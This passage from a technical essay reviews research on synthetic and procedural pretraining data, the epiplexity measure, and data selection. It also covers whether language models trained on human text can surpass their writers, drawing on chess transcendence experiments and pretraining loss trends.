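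Some chaotic rules, such as 105, 146 and 150, gave poor results on the hard puzzles and chess. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these rules may be too random to learn from, and that the best data lies between order and chaos. That explanation is doubtful for models that predict only the next row. Rule 150, for example, sets each cell to the XOR of itself and its two neighbours, so the current row determines the next one exactly.

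The models also learned more than their task required. Each row depends only on the row before it, yet models trained on complex rules attended more to the last ten rows (the correlation between complexity and attention was 0.66). Training models to predict one step ahead gave better transfer than training them to predict five.

Finzi and colleagues cite this work in support of epiplexity, since they also measured more of it for the class 4 rule 54 than for the other rules they tried. But their networks had to predict 48 steps ahead with too few layers to simulate every step, whereas a model that predicts the next row from the current one needs only the rule's eight-entry table. The shortest fast program for next-row prediction is therefore tiny for every rule. If complex rules still produce more useful networks on that task, the benefit must come from how transformers learn and not from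 the task's formally defined epiplexity.

### Other synthetic sources

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, extended the idea to language models with up to 3 billion parameters. A neural cellular automaton uses a small neural network as its update rule. For every training sequence, they created a new random rule and ran it on a 12 × 12 grid whose cells could each take one of ten values. They trained the model first on 164 million tokens of these sequences and then on ordinary text, mathematics or code.

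This brief first stage lowered the models' final perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict text, by about 4 to 6 per cent in most tests. Models trained with it reached the same loss as models trained without it up to 1.6 times faster. It also worked better than a first stage on 1.6 billion tokens of real text. Gains on reasoning tests were smaller. For example, with 32 attempts per problem, the share of school mathematics problems solved rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

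Because every sequence had its own rule, the model had to infer the rule from the earlier part of the sequence, a skill that may also help with text. Lee and colleagues found some evidence for this. Some attention heads find earlier occurrences of the current pattern, and the trained models had 22 times as many of these heads as models with random weights. Resetting the attention layers before training on text removed most of the benefit. Resetting some of the other layers improved results on web text, apparently because those layers had learned details of the automata that interfered.

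Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, found a similar mixture using sequences from simple algorithms, such as sorting, removing duplicates and balancing brackets. They trained small transformers on one kind of sequence and then on a new task. Pretraining on balanced brackets raised accuracy from 10 to 98 per cent on finding one item in a long list. Pretraining on sequences from the cellular automaton Rule 110 helped with adding numbers written backwards. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols in the best sequences for each task.

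In one case, keeping only the attention layers from the first stage gave an accuracy 80 percentage points higher than keeping the whole network, because the other layers had learned something too narrow to reuse. In larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, a first stage with only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent as much data as the main training improved results. These models reached the usual loss with 55 per cent of the usual web text, 67 per cent of the code or 86 per cent of the mathematics.

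*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) shows that passing random noise through a randomly chosen program produces better training data than the noise itself. Under controlled conditions, repeating the process enriches the data further.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), a generator model writes programs in a minimal language that can express any computation, and a learner model trains to predict their output. Neither model trains on natural data. As compute increased, the learner's loss on text, images, speech and music fell along a smooth curve. It fell much more slowly when the learner trained on random programs from the same language.

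The random programs and the chosen ones come from the same set of possible programs, so in the broad sense both sources contain the same things. But the learner's gains depended on which programs it trained on. Cowsik and colleagues rewarded programs that pushed the learner's weights in directions where it had already been making progress. They had first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by adding random bytes.

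These benefits are not universal. *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) pretrained a much smaller model, with 0.69 million parameters, on the algorithms from *Procedural Pretraining* and compared it with a model that started from random weights. After 10,000 steps of training on real data, the pretrained model was worse on three of four data sets. In a second method, a language model repeatedly rewrote the program that generates the synthetic data, and only the versions that helped were kept. This did better, but its lead over other synthetic data shrank from 0.78–1.55 points of perplexity after 2,000 steps to 0.06–0.14 after 20,000, so much of the small model's gain was faster early learning.

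### Text, chess and images

If epiplexity measures reusable structure, it might explain why training on text gives models broader abilities than training on images. Finzi and colleagues compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images. (One figure caption gives 1 billion, but the main text and method description support 5 billion.) They used models with up to 160 million parameters and a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

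Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. In all three, this structure was a tiny fraction of the total information. The images had the most information, but more than 99 per cent of it was unpredictable detail in exact pixel brightness.

The researchers also used published scaling laws to estimate epiplexity for a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ operations. Text again had the highest estimate and images the lowest, but the estimate for images rose significantly when the tokens came from a learned code for image patches instead of single pixels. Encoding the same images differently can therefore change their epiplexity considerably. A token is also not a natural unit for comparing media, since 5 billion pixels make about 4.9 million of these small images, while 5 billion characters make several thousand long books.

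The ranking fits what people know about training on text and images, but the comparison did not test transfer. Another relevant difference between text and images is that most tests of AI models consist of text.

### Choosing data by its epiplexity

A stronger test is to choose training data by its epiplexity and see whether the resulting models do better. As a first step, Finzi and colleagues re-examined Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), an existing method that samples more from the parts of a data set on which the loss is falling fast. In an earlier experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 125 billion tokens from a collection called the Pile, did better with ADO than with ordinary sampling. Finzi and colleagues found that ADO had also chosen data with higher epiplexity.

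In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (August 2026), Su, Potapczynski and colleagues reported the first methods that aim directly for high epiplexity. They first trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile. Models trained on parts with higher epiplexity tended to have better average scores on seven tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.88. But with only five data points, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

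They also found that on the Pile, a model trained only on the largest part, which consists of web pages, beat one trained with ADO. The scores of different selection methods depended mostly on how much of this part each method chose. This weakens the earlier evidence, since ADO's advantage on the Pile may have little to do with structure in general.

Su and colleagues therefore moved to a more balanced collection, the Common Pile. Their method, EpiSelect, fits a curve to the loss on each part of the data and predicts where further training would add the most epiplexity. The average scores on ten tests were:

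| Method | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| ADO | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| EpiSelect | 39.5% | 43.3% |

EpiSelect and ADO are practically tied for the smaller model, but EpiSelect leads by half a percentage point for the larger one, more than the variation between repeated runs. This modestly supports the idea. Both methods favour data on which the loss can still fall.

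### Generating data with high epiplexity

In the second half of the paper, Su and colleagues trained a generator to write text for a learner. Both started as copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The generator was rewarded according to how much each new batch reduced the learner's loss on all the text generated so far. They then fine-tuned the learner on seven language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. They compared this generator with one that never changed, one rewarded for easily predictable text, and one whose reward was based only on the latest batch.

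| Source of the learner's extra text | Average GLUE score | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | – |
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 76.0 | 1.6% |
| Reward for epiplexity | 76.7 | 0.7% |
| Reward for easy text | 75.9 | 46.8% |
| Reward for the latest batch | 76.3 | 0.2% |

The epiplexity reward gave the highest score, 2.8 points above no extra training. But every kind of generated text helped, and most of the gain came even with text that had little structure, in which almost half of the four-token sequences were repeats. About 2.2 of the 2.8 points come from a single task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, on which the original model's score varied widely between runs. Su and colleagues call the results preliminary and note that the gain isn't specific to their method.

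All the learners also became worse at predicting real text. When the generator and learner started from random weights instead of GPT-2's, the epiplexity reward made essentially no difference to the GLUE score. The benefit therefore depended on what GPT-2 had already learned from human text, unlike the benefit from the programs in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*.

The choice of reward did affect the quality of the text. The reward for easy text led to repetition, and the reward for the latest batch led towards noise. Epiplexity is meant to exclude both failures, and the epiplexity reward avoided them, with text that stayed closest to ordinary English.

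### How much structure, and which structure

Epiplexity's main limitation, which Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, is that it measures how much structure a model learns, even if that structure is irrelevant to a given task. For example, a model could absorb a great deal of information by learning every chess opening without improving at French.

In September, *Compositional Objectives* gave a mathematical version of this point for its fast substitute for epiplexity. The substitute uses an observer, a fixed network with a simple linear readout, that tries to predict an image model's internal representation. The score is higher when the readout uses many independent directions with similar strength:

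S = ½ Σ_j log₂(1 + η s_j²),

where s_j is the strength of direction j and η is a constant. The paper proves that two representations can have equal scores although one allows perfect classification and the other only guessing. For a simple illustration, suppose that each picture shows a cat or a dog on a red or a blue background, with all four combinations equally common. A representation that records only the animal varies exactly as much as one that records only the background, but only the first is any use for telling cats from dogs.

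The experiments are consistent with this. When the observer received only parts of each image, the model trained with this score reached 7.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of image, compared with 3.2 per cent when the observer received the whole image. A third model, trained to make its representation predictable, had a far more predictable representation than the second but reached only 3.3 per cent. All these accuracies are very low, and each is an average of only two runs. The formula also doesn't measure the length of a program, so its failures aren't necessarily failures of epiplexity. But the example with the cats and dogs applies to any score that ignores the task.

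The results with neural cellular automata are also evidence that the task matters. Lee and colleagues sorted their sequences by how far the program gzip could compress them. For web text, the best first stage used sequences that gzip compressed to 50 per cent or more of their original size. For computer code, the best sequences compressed to between 30 and 40 per cent, close to the 32 per cent for the code itself. Because the ranking of the data sets changed with the task, no single score for each data set, including epiplexity, could have predicted both results.

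## Can a model trained on human text surpass the people who wrote it?

The distribution-matching view implies that a model trained on human writing can at best become as able as the people who produced it. A newsletter post, AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, tries to refute a common version of this claim, that the model can't surpass the smartest of those writers. Nobody has a short program that generates human text, so instead of comparing program lengths, we have to compare abilities, such as how well the model and the writers play chess or answer questions.

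### What a perfect copy would write

The best defence of the ceiling takes one line of algebra. Suppose training succeeds completely, so that the model's probabilities P equal the human source's probabilities Q in every context. Let r(x, y) be any score for a reply y in a context x, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Σ_y P(y | x) r(x, y) = Σ_y Q(y | x) r(x, y).

The left side is the average score of the model's samples, and the right side is the average score of what people write in that context. If 70 per cent of writers get a question right, the model gets it right 70 per cent of the time. The two averages are equal for any score, so even a judge with unlimited time could not find the model's samples better on average than the human ones.

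This equality limits what the model writes under ordinary sampling, but not what it must compute to write it. A perfect copy of weak chess players blunders as often as they do, but to match them it has to predict which mistakes each player is likely to make in each position. It could therefore contain a good deal of chess knowledge that doesn't show in its games. The equality also ignores time, since a writer may have spent a week revising a page that the model produces in seconds.

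### Does prediction demand more than imitation?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that human ability doesn't limit a model trained on human text, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. In one of his examples, a person makes up nonsense words. Inventing the next word takes no skill, but giving it a probability of 20 per cent in advance would take an extraordinary understanding of the speaker. Similarly, an actress who correctly guesses which errors a character would make, and performs them, need not be as error-prone as the character.

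Some of his examples concern facts that the writer looked up. The results section of a scientific paper, for instance, reports what happened in an experiment, which its writers didn't have to predict. Other examples involve one-way functions. A hash function turns a text into a short string and is designed to be infeasible to reverse. Anyone can write a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from, but predicting those texts from their hashes would require reversing the function.

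Yudkowsky is right about the optimum. A model with unlimited computation would work out the text that produced each hash, which would lower its log loss. No value of log loss corresponds to human ability, so improvement beyond human ability still lowers the loss.

Whether training gets near the optimum is a separate question, which several readers raised in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. One conceded that the minimum of a loss function is weak evidence of the loss a particular system will reach. The hash list is a poor guide to what training will achieve, for the same reason that a pseudorandom generator's output has almost no epiplexity. Partial progress towards cracking a good hash function doesn't lower the loss, so a bounded model will predict the text as if the hash weren't there, and training won't push it towards anything better.

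Experimental results are a more promising case, because a model can get gradually better at guessing them. But the gain in log loss is small. Suppose a paper tests a drug that had an even chance of working, and a model loses 2 bits per token on the paper's 10,000 tokens. Predicting the outcome would reduce the total loss of 20,000 bits by one bit, while predicting scientists' phrasing slightly better could reduce it by hundreds. The single bits add up over millions of papers, but a network of limited size lowers its loss faster by learning other things first.

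Language models surpassed people at predicting text some time ago. A commenter on *The Slogan Strikes Again* points out that they far outperform the best humans at Claude Shannon's guessing game, in which players guess how a text continues, but adds that people are still much more generally intelligent. That second judgement is debatable in late 2026, but models' general intelligence plainly didn't rise in step with their ability to predict text. Predicting text better than people isn't enough to surpass them at everything they write about, or models would have done so years ago.

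### Sutskever's imaginary expert

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more optimistic argument in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia. He called text "a projection of the world" and argued that a network has to learn some representation of the process behind the text to compress it well (transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023).

In an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever explained how this could take a model beyond its data. Someone could ask a good enough network what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. The network would have learned from ordinary people's writing how thoughts and character lead to behaviour, and it could extrapolate from that. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

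When a human text introduces a genius, the text that follows is usually an ordinary author's idea of what a genius would say. A model at the likelihood optimum would predict exactly that, rather than what a real genius would say. If the prompt is unlike anything the source produces, the expected loss does not constrain the answer, because it averages only over contexts that occur. Sutskever's route to surpassing human authors therefore depends on how a network generalises, and two networks with the same expected loss could behave quite differently.

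Asking a model for a better result than any in its data can still work in practice. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper on chess is described below, mention the Decision Transformer, which learns from records of behaviour labelled with how well each attempt went. Its users could get better behaviour than the best recorded attempt this way. Prompting a chatbot to answer as an expert is a looser version of the same method, though text on the internet rarely comes with a reliable score.

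Sutskever's first step, inferring from good prediction that a network has modelled the underlying process, is also open to doubt. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly but couldn't readily apply Newton's law. By November 2025, Sutskever was more guarded. He told Patel that inadequate generalisation might help explain why models did so much better on evaluations than in real work.

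### Playing chess better than the players in the data

Zhang and colleagues found a route past the writers that needs neither superhuman prediction nor an imaginary expert. They call it transcendence. Their mathematical setting has k experts, f₁ to f_k, and each example in the training data comes from an expert chosen at random. The source is therefore the average of the experts,

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x).

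A reward r(x, y) measures how good the answer y is for the input x, and R(f) is the average reward of a model or expert f on a set of test inputs. A model transcends its data if its R is higher than the best single expert's. The ideal learner here has unlimited data and can fit any function, so it learns f̄ exactly.

Their first proposition is that this learner never transcends. Reward is an average over answers, so

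R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

A model that copies the mixture perfectly performs exactly as well as the experts do on average. This theorem restates the earlier argument for a ceiling in terms of experts.

The result changes if one samples differently. Temperature is a setting, τ, that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before sampling. In the usual form,

P_τ(y) = P(y)^(1/τ) / Σ_y′ P(y′)^(1/τ).

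At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. As τ approaches zero, almost all the probability goes to the most likely answer. (The paper's formula divides the probabilities by τ where the usual one divides their logarithms, but the limit is the same.) In this limit the model always gives the answer that would win a vote among the experts.

Suppose three players each find the best move in some position 40 per cent of the time and otherwise make one particular blunder. If their blunders all differ, the mixture of their moves gives the best move a probability of 40 per cent and each blunder 20 per cent. If all three make the same blunder, its probability is 60 per cent.

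| Temperature | Best move, if the blunders differ | Best move, if the blunder is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 2% |

Low temperature removes errors that people make in different ways and entrenches errors that most of them make in the same way.

According to the second proposition, a model transcends its experts at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always picking its most likely answer beats every expert. Two further propositions describe cases that meet this condition. In one, a single expert knows the best answer but sometimes answers at random. If a chess player has ten legal moves and chooses at random 30 per cent of the time, the best move has a probability of 73 per cent and every other move 3 per cent, so a model that copies this player and samples at low temperature plays perfectly. In the other case,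 each expert is perfect on some inputs and random on the rest. If one expert knows openings and another knows endgames, and there are ten legal moves, the best move always has a probability of 55 per cent and the others 5 per cent each. Low-temperature sampling then gives the best answer everywhere, which beats both experts as long as the test includes both openings and endgames.

### The chess ratings

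To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The models read each game as a string of characters giving the moves and the result, and never saw a board, the players' ratings or the rules. The researchers rated three levels of the chess engine Stockfish by playing them against bots on Lichess, then had each model play 100 games against each level. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

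At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of roughly 1,450 to 1,500. The first model's rating was at least 450 points above that of every player in its data. Under the standard formula for chess ratings, a player with that advantage is expected to score more than 90 per cent against the weaker player. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared, as the first proposition predicts. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them at any temperature.

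The gain came mainly from a small number of positions. The researchers took 100 games by the first model and used Stockfish to estimate its chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance only from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent on average, but by more than five percentage points in some positions. It also made the model choose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.6. Small average gains can matter a lot because one bad move can lose a game. Reducing a player's blunder rate from 5 to 2 per cent of moves raises the chance of playing 38 moves without a blunder from 14 to 46 per cent.

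Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data wasn't diverse enough. They measured the entropy of players' choices in common positions with more than 100 recorded moves. It was highest for players rated up to 1,000 and lowest for those rated up to 1,500. They write that a player rated 1,000 resembles a noisy player rated 1,500, but one rated 1,500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2,000. Stronger players may share gaps in their knowledge that a vote can't fill.

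That is plausible, but it is based on three models, and there is a simpler explanation. The two successful models both ended up near 1,500, which may be close to the limit for a network of this size that plays from a string of characters without seeing the board, no matter whose games it learns from. Training a larger network on the same games would help to separate the two explanations.

In an artificial classification task with five noisy experts, the researchers varied the experts' diversity directly, and transcendence appeared when diversity was high and the temperature was low. Lower temperatures also improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. This supports the idea that denoising also occurs outside chess, but the researchers didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training data.

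### Why this is not new structure

Transcendence shows that a model trained on weak players need not play weakly. This is consistent with the distribution-matching view, because the theorem assumes a model that matches its source exactly and contains nothing else. The improvement comes from one extra line of code that sharpens the model's probabilities after training.

Likelihood training even penalizes that line. In the example with three different blunders, the exact mixture has an expected loss of 1.92 bits per move. Sharpening the model to a temperature of 0.1 raises the loss to about 6 bits, because the players still make blunders that the model now gives almost no probability. Choosing between the two models by log loss would therefore select the exact mixture, which is the weaker player.

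The method also requires that the best answer already be the most common one, so it can't produce an answer that nobody would give. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results offer no evidence of novel solutions that a human expert couldn't have devised.

The chess experiment involves some learned structure that the theorem leaves out. After about the fifteenth move, almost every game reaches a position that no other game in the data contains, so the network can't simply tally the moves that different players made there. It has to treat similar positions alike to estimate what the players would do. A map of its internal activity grouped positions partly by which side was winning, although training never gave it an evaluation. But predicting the players' moves already requires much of this structure, and the experiment doesn't show that the network learned more about chess than the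 players knew.

Some of the theorem's limits come from its assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. In real text, people write more about what they know. For example, a doctor might be right 90 per cent of the time about medicine and 50 per cent about law, and a lawyer might have the opposite record. On a test that covers both subjects equally, each scores 70 per cent. If both write equally about everything, a perfect copy of their writing also scores 70 per cent. If each writes only about their own subject, the copy scores 90 per cent at ordinary temperature. Zhang and colleagues leave this case to future work, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) studies it as skill selection. Its third category, after denoising and selection, is skill generalisation, in which a model combines pieces of knowledge that no single expert had all of. This comes closest to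 learning something new, although the pieces still come from the experts.

### Separating pretraining from reinforcement learning

In mathematics, AI systems have gone well beyond the text they learned from, producing solutions that nobody had written down before. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that its model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases.

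Likelihood training may not have produced these results. After pretraining, developers train their strongest models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. The scores for those attempts can come from a proof checker or from running a program, so they carry information that isn't in any human text. Like AlphaZero, the model then has no fixed source to match. The models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, but notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and reasoning text all arrived within a few months of each other. One of its four measures, based on a test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

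A base model is a model after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning, and its log loss measures what likelihood training has achieved. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure is independent of reinforcement learning. Kaplan published the company's loss curve in response to Pachocki's.

OpenAI's figures let us roughly separate the two stages. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. It concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. If so, the biggest improvements of that period are weak evidence about what imitating human text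 can achieve.

This comparison may be misleading because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the change. If the new tokens were 10 per cent longer, an unchanged loss per token would mean about 9 per cent fewer bits for the same text, so the model could have improved even if the curve were flat. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the whole shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

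### What has falling loss brought?

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's base models, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it. Because the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token was growing by about 2 per cent a year and is now growing by about 17 per cent a year.

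gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this may be OpenAI catching up. By that account the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model released around March 2026 then brought two years of research into use at once. This would explain the timing without any lasting change in the pace of research. For the ceiling, though, the cause matters less than what the lower loss brought with it.

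The evidence is mixed. Raschka, like Pachocki, treats pretraining as the foundation for later progress. In his account, pretraining supplies the knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. He is struck by how well the loss still tracks models' perceived performance, even though it doesn't measure success at tasks. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) plotted language models' average benchmark scores against the number of bits they needed per character of text and fitted a straight line. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on AI development on it.

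This link looks loose, because the break of February 2026 does not appear in ECI and MCI, two broader measures of capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at the evaluator METR suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Log loss scores a prediction that the model makes without writing anything first, while most hard tests let it write at length before answering. A base model could therefore become much better at prediction without an equal gain on those tests.

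Nobody knows which loss corresponds to which ability. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a post in which Yudkowsky made this point about Pachocki's graph, writing that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on its vertical axis. The curve therefore can't show whether a base model is approaching or passing a human ceiling.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building models and a public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, six years of better data helped as much as using 12 times the computation, while six years of better recipes helped only as much as using 3.7 times. They judged the models by ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, so none came near an expert's level. But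 their result fits the version of the distribution-matching view in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, where the limit depends on what text the developer chooses.

Zhang and colleagues capped the ability of the chess players in the training data, then measured whether a model trained only by likelihood exceeded that cap. None of this work does the same for language.

### Which form of the claim survives?

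A model that matched human text exactly, sampled at temperature 1 in contexts that people write in, would do exactly as well on average as the people who write in them. It could still outscore the best individual author, since a model that copies both a doctor's and a lawyer's writing can outscore each of them on a test covering both fields. Matching their average performance also doesn't constrain what the model computes before it writes.

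Even this limit disappears once someone selects among the samples. Suppose a model that perfectly imitates mathematicians' writing correctly proves some hard theorem in one attempt out of a thousand, the same rate as the mathematicians. With a proof checker to reject the failures, a thousand attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one correct proof, and 5,000 attempts, more than any mathematician has time for, give more than 99 per cent. So even if a model's average sample were no better than human work, people could still get better results by selecting among its samples, and reinforcement learning can then make the successful attempts more common.

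It is still an open question whether likelihood training on human text can by itself give a model methods that none of the writers had. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the objective would reward such methods, and in the experiments with hidden inputs, small networks learned methods that their artificial sources don't use. A good test for language would give a strong base model problems that people solved only after its training cutoff, take one ordinary sample for each, and compare its success rate with that of experts who hadn't seen the solutions either.
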